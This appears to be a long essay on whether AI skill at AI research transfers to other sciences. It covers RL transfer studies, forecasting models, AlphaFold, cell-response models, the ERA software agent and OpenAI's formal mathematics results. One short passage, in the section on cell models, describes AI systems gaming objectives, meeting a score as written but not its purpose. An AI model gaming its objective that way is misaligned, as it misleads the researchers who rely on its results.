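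A year later, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a raw model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems had almost nothing to do with programming. Its score on GPQA Diamond stayed at 43.4%. Another copy, trained on questions mostly from science and engineering, dropped to 38.9%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of four or five points could easily be luck. Luck is a harder explanation for the 15-point rise that Huan and colleagues found in a model more than three times as large. The larger model may have gained more because it knew more science to which it could apply better reasoning, but these two experiments can't establish that.

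Yin and colleagues also trained a copy on ordinary chat requests, replacing the verifier with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This copy was never shown a correct answer, yet it scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. An error analysis suggested that both had improved at reasoning rather than formatting, since formatting mistakes had been rare from the start. Apparently a raw model has a good deal of general reasoning ability, which almost any sensible training brings out. Such improvement transfers easily because the model nearly had the ability already. The result is much weaker evidence about skills that a model acquires only after months of practice on AI research.

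Training a model to choose between attempts at a problem is closer to training scientific judgement than training it to produce them. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes models trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Models trained on mathematics also got better at picking good programs, but models trained on programs improved only slightly at mathematics. One suggested reason is that tests sometimes pass faulty code or fail sound code, which makes the training signal poorer. Another is that judging code takes a wider range of knowledge. AI research consists largely of code, so transfer from it to other sciences would more closely resemble the weaker case. Even the stronger case involves only choosing between solutions to a given problem, which is much easier than deciding which problem to work on.

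### From exam questions to long tasks

Unlike an exam, research takes hours or weeks of work with tools. There is less evidence on how agents generalise, since researchers mostly test an agent on tasks resembling those it trained on, as *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out. One exception is *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which describes versions of a small model that trained inside a simulated computer on mathematics, software engineering or general material. Each version improved somewhat outside its own subject. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that skills transfer better when the training environment gives the agent a lot of information about its current state and requires complex planning. AI research seems to have both features.

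Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the best account of what transfers. They trained a very large model that was already good at programming on 1,700 tasks written by experts. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on a benchmark of twenty multi-hour projects, much longer than any training task, where its successes rose from one to five.

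Mehta and colleagues then read the records of tasks that only the trained model had solved. The original model had usually completed most of the work. In the median failed run on one benchmark, it passed 86% of the tests for the feature it was supposed to build. In its failed runs, it had forgotten a requirement, tested only the cases its program already handled, broken something that used to work, or relied on an assumption it hadn't checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes. Mehta and colleagues conclude that what carries over is "a way of finishing work", and that the original model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

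The drilled system's worst failing was that it relied on its score, while the trained model had learned to build its own check when nobody gave it one. That way of finishing work would be useful in geology, but six coding benchmarks can't show that it carries over. Mehta and colleagues do mention an earlier experiment by their group in which the training and test tasks differed more. Training on office work alone raised the score on a software benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. All three work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this sort, so they have an interest in the result.

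MLExpert comes closest to the drilled system of the thought experiment (Du, Shi and colleagues, *MLExpert*, 2026). It is a fairly small model, with 35 billion parameters, trained on past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward after each experiment it ran, from −1 for code that crashed because of the model's own mistake to about 2 for a gold-medal result. On a benchmark of 22 such contests, the share in which it won a medal rose from 37.9% to 72.7%. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, much larger general models, won medals in the same share of contests when they used the same tools.

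Du and colleagues report that MLExpert also improved on NatureBench Lite, a set of ten scientific tasks. This result is consistent with direct transfer, but the improvement may not have come from machine learning, because MLExpert's training included demonstrations on tasks that the team had derived from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They removed any that overlapped with the benchmark, but the model had still practised on science. Du and colleagues call the ability that generalises "optimization capability", a term that also describes what the drilled system did with the cliff. MLExpert ties with Kimi-K3 on machine-learning contests but reached that level in a different way, so someone could run a simpler version of the geology test by giving both unpublished problems from a science that neither has practised.

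### Whether abilities rise together

In 2025, Epoch AI compared many models on many benchmarks and found that one dimension of general capability explained much of the difference between their scores. A second dimension separated out models that are good at working as agents but relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

A common factor of this sort is weaker evidence for transfer than it seems. A developer with more chips, more data and better staff will improve its models at everything at once, so scores in different fields can rise together even if skill in one doesn't carry over to another. Training experiments are better evidence because the researchers change only one thing. They also show how easily scores on different tests can diverge. The eight training runs that Yin and colleagues compared gave similar results in mathematics and programming, but their scores on one test of open-ended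 conversation ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%.

In July 2025, METR compared AI models' time horizons across fields. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In software, contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were growing at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model that could manage an hour or two of programming could fail at a minute or two of clicking through menus. Progress in self-driving cars was much slower.

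The figures are out of date. Models have since become far better at operating a computer, as their OSWorld scores show, and Chan and colleagues write that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. The comparison still suggests something about transfer. Skill at programming did not by itself make models good at operating a computer, but the gap closed quickly once developers had reason to work on that too. The comparison is less informative about science, because its science questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test, and answering such questions is a small part of a scientist's work.

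### How one forecast gets from AI research to everything else

Forecasters predicting when AI will surpass people at everything have to estimate how much skill at AI research transfers to other fields. The AI Futures Model, published at the end of 2025 by the group behind *AI 2027*, includes an explicit estimate. It first predicts when AI will be able to take over all the coding at an AI company, then when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which can do all of the company's AI research and matches its best human researcher in research taste. Taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, measured so that someone with twice the taste gets twice the value from each experiment. The model assumes that a top researcher, roughly one in a thousand, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

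After that point, the AI's taste keeps rising in the model. The increase is measured in jumps, each equal to the gap between the median and the top human researcher. Each jump multiplies taste by 3.7, so an AI one jump above the best human would have about 14 times the taste of the median researcher (3.7 × 3.7), and an AI two jumps above would have about 51 times.

The model includes a number for how many jumps above the superhuman AI researcher an AI must be before it matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI with good enough taste in machine-learning experiments therefore counts as an expert in law and geology too, although nothing in the model represents geology itself. Its makers call this translation from AI research skill to general skill "very rough", and the predicted time between automated coding and superintelligence depends partly on it.

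Skill at AI research could plausibly carry over to other sciences. A system with fifty times the research taste of an ordinary researcher may well have gained it by reasoning better, which would also make it better at other things. But chess programs have been far better than the best human players for many years, and they can only play chess. Any estimate of the number of jumps has to allow for both possibilities.

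The milestone's definition also counts both direct transfer and the indirect route. To qualify, an AI must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. In that time a superhuman AI researcher could train many specialised systems, so the model could be right about the milestone even if the original system never learned other sciences such as geology.

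### Which would come first

Paleka predicts almost the opposite order of automation from Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI. Paleka expects AI research to be automated first and fairly steadily, because every serious AI company is already trying hard to automate it and few easy gains remain. Other intellectual work gets little attention until then, except where it brings in money or helps to attract staff and investors. For a year or two, public models may even do much worse at such work than they could, because nobody has tried to bring out their abilities. Once AI research is automated, companies will find it worthwhile to automate the rest quickly. Automation would therefore feel more abrupt to a teacher or a novelist than to an AI researcher. On this view, the other sciences may change very fast even if skill at AI research carries over poorly to them, provided that developers turn to them.

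Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it automates research, because research takes so many different abilities. They also expect AI companies to focus on routine office work, because customers will pay directly for an agent that does it, whereas a company that does research captures only part of the value of that research. They therefore expect the public to live through several waves of disruption before science speeds up much.

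So far, the evidence within AI companies supports Paleka's view. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, note that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by its AI systems rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and no comparable change has occurred in ordinary jobs. They also expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. However, if the sudden rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads is real, progress has not been very steady. Models have also beaten forecasts in mathematics, even though AI research is not yet fully automated.

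Erdil and Barnett can point out that nobody has yet automated AI research in the strict sense. If the remaining part requires a very wide range of abilities, companies may well automate a lot of office work before they automate that part. AI's recent progress in using ordinary software also matters more for a clerk's job than for a programmer's.

The two predictions are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of research. Erdil and Barnett reason from the jobs of medical scientists and others who handle samples and equipment, while AI researchers can do nearly everything at a keyboard. Much of what both sides argue is consistent with AI research being automated first, then office work, and laboratory science last. The two sides still disagree about whether AI research will be automated before most office jobs, and current evidence can't settle that.

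Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed leaned towards Paleka's order, describing models that first get good at coding, then work more independently and eventually become capable of scientific discovery. This is only modest support, because the sample wasn't random (182 people were invited), none of the planned questions were about other sciences, and the interviews took place before most of the past year's progress. A participant who brought up biology and chemistry expected milestones in those fields to come later, because laboratory tests are slow.

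Two other participants disagreed, in effect, about how general the first automated AI researcher would be. One, a start-up founder, thought that a model with uneven abilities would get stuck on whatever it was bad at, so AI could only really improve itself once its abilities were more even. If so, a system that fully automated AI research would already be good at most other things. The other, a scientist at a leading AI company, thought such companies would want to sell their systems to outsiders instead of trying to automate every field themselves, because they have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI".

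## Using automated AI researchers to build AI for other sciences

AI companies know much less about chemistry than about AI, but that might not matter much if they use automated AI researchers to build models for chemists. Given the results of a million reactions, an automated researcher that had never learned any chemistry could design a model to suit the data, train it, test it on reactions held back from training, and keep revising it until the predictions stopped improving. Chemists would then use the finished model, and the automated researcher would have done only AI research.

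Using automated AI researchers to build AI for a science such as chemistry requires data that already exist or can be simulated, a target that chemists care about and a program can score, and a learning method that works with the available data. An automated AI researcher would help most with the learning method. It might also devise better ways to score a model, but a person or robot would still have to measure the chemical reactions.

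### What AlphaFold had to work with

AlphaFold is the best precedent for the indirect route, although people built it. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Its maker, Google's DeepMind, was best known at the time for programs that play board games. Two of AlphaFold's creators later shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Structural biologists around the world spent the next half-century adding to it. They mostly grew crystals of a protein and worked out its shape from how the crystals scattered X-rays, though later they also used magnetic resonance and electron microscopes. A single structure could take years. Journals began requiring authors to deposit their structures, and the archive held about 170,000 by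 the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

The target was precise, because a protein structure specifies the position of each atom. Predictions could also be tested in CASP, a blind contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures a laboratory has measured but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors score them from 0 to 100 against the measurements. On the hardest proteins, the best entries scored around 40 in 2016, and AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 in 2020.

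The archive grew by only about a third between those contests, and DeepMind's rivals could download the same structures. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better learning method and the computing power behind it. DeepMind also got more out of the data by having AlphaFold 2 predict shapes for some 350,000 more proteins, then training it again on the predictions with the highest confidence scores. An automated AI researcher could look for gains like this wherever a comparable archive exists, but such archives are rare in the life sciences. The sequences and molecular structures AlphaFold used were the exceptions to the US National Academies' complaint.

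### Models of how cells respond

When a biologist switches a gene off or turns it up, many other genes change their activity in response. A model that predicted those changes could make many experiments unnecessary. Several groups have trained models on measurements from millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn general rules about how genes work together. Others built models specifically to predict the effects of gene changes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that one of these, GEARS, outperformed the alternatives its developers chose for comparison.

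Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, GEARS among them, against much cruder methods. They used an experiment in which biologists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of human cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The competing "additive" method simply combines the two separate effects. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of some third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that turning up both will increase it sixfold. (It adds logarithms, so the effects multiply.)

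All seven models made substantially larger errors than the additive method. They were also poor at finding interactions, where two changes together have an effect that their separate effects wouldn't predict. None beat a method that always predicts no change. For genes that weren't altered in the training data, none consistently did better than predicting the average result of all the changes in that data.

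Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but they asked the models' developers to check the code. When one group sent a correction that made its model perform worse, Ahlmann-Eltze's team reported the original result. Other teams got similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) describe work at the drug company Pfizer in which a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning ones. In *Systema*, three of the models performed about as well as plain averages across ten datasets.

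Researchers still disagree about how poorly the large models perform. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that the models do better on some measures in newer comparisons, and concludes that "the jury is still out". *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this result on four datasets and a related task. In October 2026 the Zitnik Lab at Harvard announced that it had tested language models built to reason about biology and found that they often don't use the biological data they receive.

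These models started with less of everything AlphaFold had. Biologists had altered hundreds or a few thousand genes in a handful of cell lines. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, began an annual public contest for such models only in 2025. The supply of data is growing. In June 2025, the drug-discovery company Xaira released a 521-gigabyte dataset for training such models (Buntz, 2025, *How Xaira aims to fuel biology's 'ImageNet moment'*).

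A bad score may be a harder problem than a shortage of data. If predicting the average does well on a measure, an automated AI researcher told to improve that measure could spend a lot of money building a model that does little more than predict the average. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including systems that met their objective as written but not its purpose. Researchers can also replace slow laboratory tests with a model of the cell. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, in *rbio1*, train language models this way and call the cell models "soft verifiers". A cell model's score is quick to compute, but it can reward a wrong answer wherever the cell model is wrong.

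### Agents that write scientific software

Once people have supplied the data and a sensible score, AI systems can already do much of the rest. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called ERA, which rewrites a program again and again to raise its score. A language model receives a description of the task, the data, the scoring rule and sometimes a research idea, such as a summary of a published method. It writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it. ERA then picks one of the programs so far for the language model to improve, choosing whichever has the highest value of

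rank + *c* × (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *v*)

Here rank reflects how well the program scored relative to the others, *n* is the number of programs so far, *v* counts the program and all its descendants, and *N* is the sum of *v* over all programs. The constant *c*, which the team set to 1, controls how much the search explores. A high-scoring program gets picked often, but each descendant lowers its value, so the search can return to less-explored programs when a frequently picked one stops leading to improvements.

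The team developed ERA on 16 Kaggle contests, like those on which MLExpert trained, and then applied it to six scientific problems. One was combining measurements of single cells from different laboratories, where differences in equipment can look like differences in biology. ERA tuned its programs on one dataset, and the team tested them on six others containing 1.7 million cells in total. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every method on the public leaderboard. The top program scored 14% higher than the best published method. ERA produced it on the 429th attempt by combining that method with another published one, using one to remove the broad differences between laboratories and the other to remove the local ones.

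The team also had ERA forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its average error was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. The error measure also penalises misplaced confidence. ERA was tested retrospectively, whereas the expert teams had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome and may have worked with figures that officials later corrected.

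People supplied most of the ideas behind the successful single-cell programs. ERA beat the leaderboard with 6 of 11 basic methods, nearly all of them published, and with 29 of 55 combinations of those methods, but with only 5 of 21 ideas from Google's AI research assistants. Although the sample is small, it fits the pattern in which AI systems carry out research ideas better than they choose them.

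A later version of the paper tests whether better language models write better scientific software. It compares ERA, limited to 128 programs, with the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same model.

| Language model | Single cells: separate attempts | Single cells: ERA | Flu forecasts: separate attempts | Flu forecasts: ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
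| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Higher scores are better on the single-cell task, and lower scores are better on the flu task. Repeated single-cell runs typically differ by about 0.01, so several gaps in those columns could be luck. The flu results are clearer. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut ERA's error by 22%, without anyone giving ERA more epidemiological knowledge. All these scores are probably somewhat better than they would be on new data, because they were measured on the same data the search was optimizing for. Still, this is how the indirect route should work, with better AI producing better software for another science.

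AlphaEvolve, a Google system that iteratively improves programs, has found new mathematical algorithms. It also sped up a computation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%. This suggests that the same kind of search can serve both AI research and other sciences.

People chose the problem, the data and the score for all of ERA's tasks. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from genuine discovery, which they say requires reasoning about theories and causes. They think their system makes some progress towards such discovery, but they forecast "a significant acceleration" only for fields in which machines can score the solutions.

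### Do specialised models still have an advantage?

If general models become good enough at biology, nobody will need to build specialised ones. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one test, models had to design a new protein around a given fragment. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), an internal OpenAI model met the criteria with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model.

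The general model did far worse at AlphaFold's original problem, predicting a whole protein structure from its sequence. OpenAI's internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI also used specialised models to help choose which designs to make in the lab. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which relays a report in *Nature*, adds that some scientists suspect the language models of partly reproducing their training data.

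A model trained on a large archive of data directly relevant to a question can still answer it far better than a general model. A general model can also use a specialised one as a tool, so an automated AI researcher that couldn't predict protein structures itself might still do useful protein research with a model it had built.

### A second look at an existing atlas

AI systems can also search existing data for findings that people have missed. In March 2026 the biotechnology company PerturbAI (2026) released an atlas of gene disruptions in the mouse brain, made with the chip company NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and 10x Genomics. Orelli (2026) reports in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* that the atlas covers 1,947 genes linked to disease and more than 7.7 million cells from 74 mice. That autumn, OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research gave the atlas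 to GPT-Rosalind, a model that OpenAI had specialised for the life sciences.

The team ran nearly 2,000 copies as agents, about one for each gene. Each agent examined how cells had responded to the loss of its gene, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. The team then combined the reports into a "reasoning atlas". The agents finished in 32 minutes. The team estimates that people going through the genes one at a time would have needed months to a year, but IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* points out that nobody ran a human team for comparison.

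One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease that resembles Parkinson's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, cells with disrupted DCTN1 had more activity in the genes involved in making cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research suggesting that cells may make more cholesterol when they have trouble moving it. Another lead concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, which work together to control cell growth. In some neurons of the cerebellum, disrupting Tsc2 changed the activity of many genes that help neurons communicate, while disrupting Tsc1 had less effect.

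In a blind comparison of 20 pairs of reports, biologists preferred the report by many agents in 75% of their reviews and the one by a single agent in 16.7%, and the rest were ties, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). On the largest workload, the many agents cited over 700 publications and the single agent cited 11. These results are good evidence that dividing up the work helps, but weak evidence that the explanations are true, since an expert can prefer a report that turns out to be wrong.

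No one has yet tested the proposed mechanisms in a laboratory. For DCTN1, biologists would have to check whether cholesterol ends up in the wrong places in neurons that lack a working copy of the gene, and then whether correcting this protects the neurons. The preprint of 16 October had also not been peer-reviewed. The agents worked for half an hour, but PerturbAI had first needed months to produce the atlas. Agents using a better model could reanalyze it tomorrow and perhaps find more, but mice have over 20,000 genes, and the atlas doesn't include disruptions of most of them.

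### Could better learning methods replace missing data?

A proponent of the indirect route might reply that AI research will also solve the data problem. A child becomes fluent after hearing many thousands of times fewer words than a large language model trains on, so learning methods much more efficient than today's must be possible, and an automated AI researcher's job would be to find them. AlphaFold 2 already got far more out of the Protein Data Bank than earlier methods did. On this argument, a few more advances of that size would mean that gaps in the data no longer matter.

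Better methods could reduce the amount of data a field needs. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 genes causes a disease, and that an experiment can switch off any group of genes and show whether the disease-causing gene is among them. Testing the genes one by one takes about 512 experiments on average, while switching off half of the remaining candidates each time takes ten. No method can guarantee the answer in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can form only 512 patterns, too few to tell 1,024 genes apart. The better method therefore needs about a fiftieth as many experiments, and that number can't be reduced further unless something already known rules out some of the genes.

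Sometimes the data don't contain the answer. For example, gene A might double the activity of a third gene, and gene B might triple it. Turning up both might increase it sixfold, if their effects multiply, or only triple it, if A and B work through the same switch. Experiments on A alone or B alone give the same results in either case, so even a perfect learner with a billion such experiments couldn't tell which is true. A good learner would predict sixfold, because only about 4% of the combinations that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined showed a detectable interaction. But a biologist looking for two drugs that work unexpectedly well together needs to find the exceptions.

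Their experiments also show that the kind of data matters. Learning first from atlases of undisturbed cells worked only slightly better than starting from random numbers. A simple linear model consistently did best when it had first learned from the same kind of gene disruptions in another cell line. ERA's results on COVID-19 forecasting were similar. ERA rebuilt eight published methods and matched or beat the original forecasts with six of them. The inventors of the other two had used outside data that ERA didn't have.

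Enthusiasts can reasonably reply that the missing information may exist somewhere else. If biochemists already know that A and B act through the same switch, a model that has read their papers can predict the interaction without a new experiment. AlphaFold used protein sequences that biologists had collected for other reasons, which turned out to contain clues about shape because evolution tends to change touching parts of a protein together. In principle, the laws of physics also determine what a cell does, though nobody can simulate a whole cell from them. We can't know in advance how many other answers existing data contains, but a system that could search all of it might find many.

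For some questions, the usual data are the wrong kind. Biologists can grow and alter cells in a dish by the million, but the Luo Lab at Stanford notes that "a cell in a dish is not a cell in a brain", where surrounding cells affect what it does. If a gene matters only because of those neighbours, an AI that learns more efficiently still can't find that out from the dish. It could work out which few mice to study to settle the question, but somebody would still have to study them.

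## The evidence from mathematics and theory

Mathematics should be the easiest science to automate after AI research, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. If AI systems had failed there, that would be strong evidence against premise 2. Success is weaker evidence for the premise, because most sciences lack those advantages.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But FrontierMath tests only final answers, and mathematicians mostly want proofs that settle open questions. In February, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company tried a model on ten research problems that their authors had already solved. In May, another of its models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI released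 *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems that had been open for a decade or more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the computing needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. People then worked with the model to write up its arguments. Experts who read them complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

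### How Lean checks a proof

All ten results came with formal proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI uses Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking such proofs. In ordinary mathematical writing, authors skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, but in Lean every definition and step has one exact meaning. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The kernel rejects any proof with a bad step, so the author's reliability doesn't matter.

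Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later. Anyone relying on a Lean proof should therefore check for remaining gaps, and for extra axioms that assume what the author was supposed to prove. Quartz (2026) reports that the August proofs had no gaps.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, a famous open problem, but defines "prime" in a way that accidentally includes every odd number. The formal theorem is then trivial to prove, and Lean will accept the proof. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or important.

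A formal proof may not even match the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which equals −1 rather than 1 at x = 0, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a proof that Lean accepted, although the argument it had been asked to translate was still wrong.

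### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a flow that blows up.

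OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. It started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pool the groups' most useful ideas. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of some 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's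 *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

The agents also built on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing. It combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows, or layers, into one flow that blows up. A smooth outside force pushes the fluid in each layer, but in the two mathematicians' work the combined force was rough. The agents made it smooth, as the prize problem requires. A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, made similar progress at almost the same time. Working with several companies' models, they had just announced a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. They accused OpenAI of having had access to their work. OpenAI denies this, though it says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its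 products helped to improve its models.

Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Many of them also cared more about a different version of the problem, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official wording allows a force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians proved within ten days that OpenAI's method can't work without one. Howlett calls the force a loophole. That seems a little harsh, since the option had been in the official problem for 26 years and Córdoba points out that all known fluids are under some outside force. Still, although the agents settled the problem as written, the version that most experts had been working on remains open.

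Bastounis and colleagues then compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they differ. At one point, the written proof controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean proof needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the two reach different bounds by different arguments. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem looks safe, but experts have to check the paper in the usual way. (Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a program that always succeeds, but it doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular paper.)

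### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an internal model, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one problem, it published results for about one in eleven. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The exceptions included two of the most striking claims, one about the Riemann zeta function and one about the Hodge conjecture.

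OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until they can replicate it with the released model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company didn't publish its prompts, although its independent advisory group had urged AI companies to do so, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A prompt can contain a useful hint, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had.

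Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs. The count is 719 because OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One had a sign error, which also ruined a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

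Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but experts have not read all the manuscripts carefully, so the true error rate could be higher. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Opinions of the writing also vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the advisory group said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse them.

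### Physics and computer science

A physicist's calculations also take few resources, but even a flawless calculation may not describe our universe. OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory shows how much a proof can add. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But mathematicians had never proved that the theory "exists", meaning that some well-defined mathematical object satisfies all its requirements without approximations. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to prove that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

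On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved existence, but not the mass gap. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. Outsiders found it hard to tell what the company was claiming. In a blog post titled *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Peter Woit at first wondered whether "existence" meant existence only in a small volume of space.

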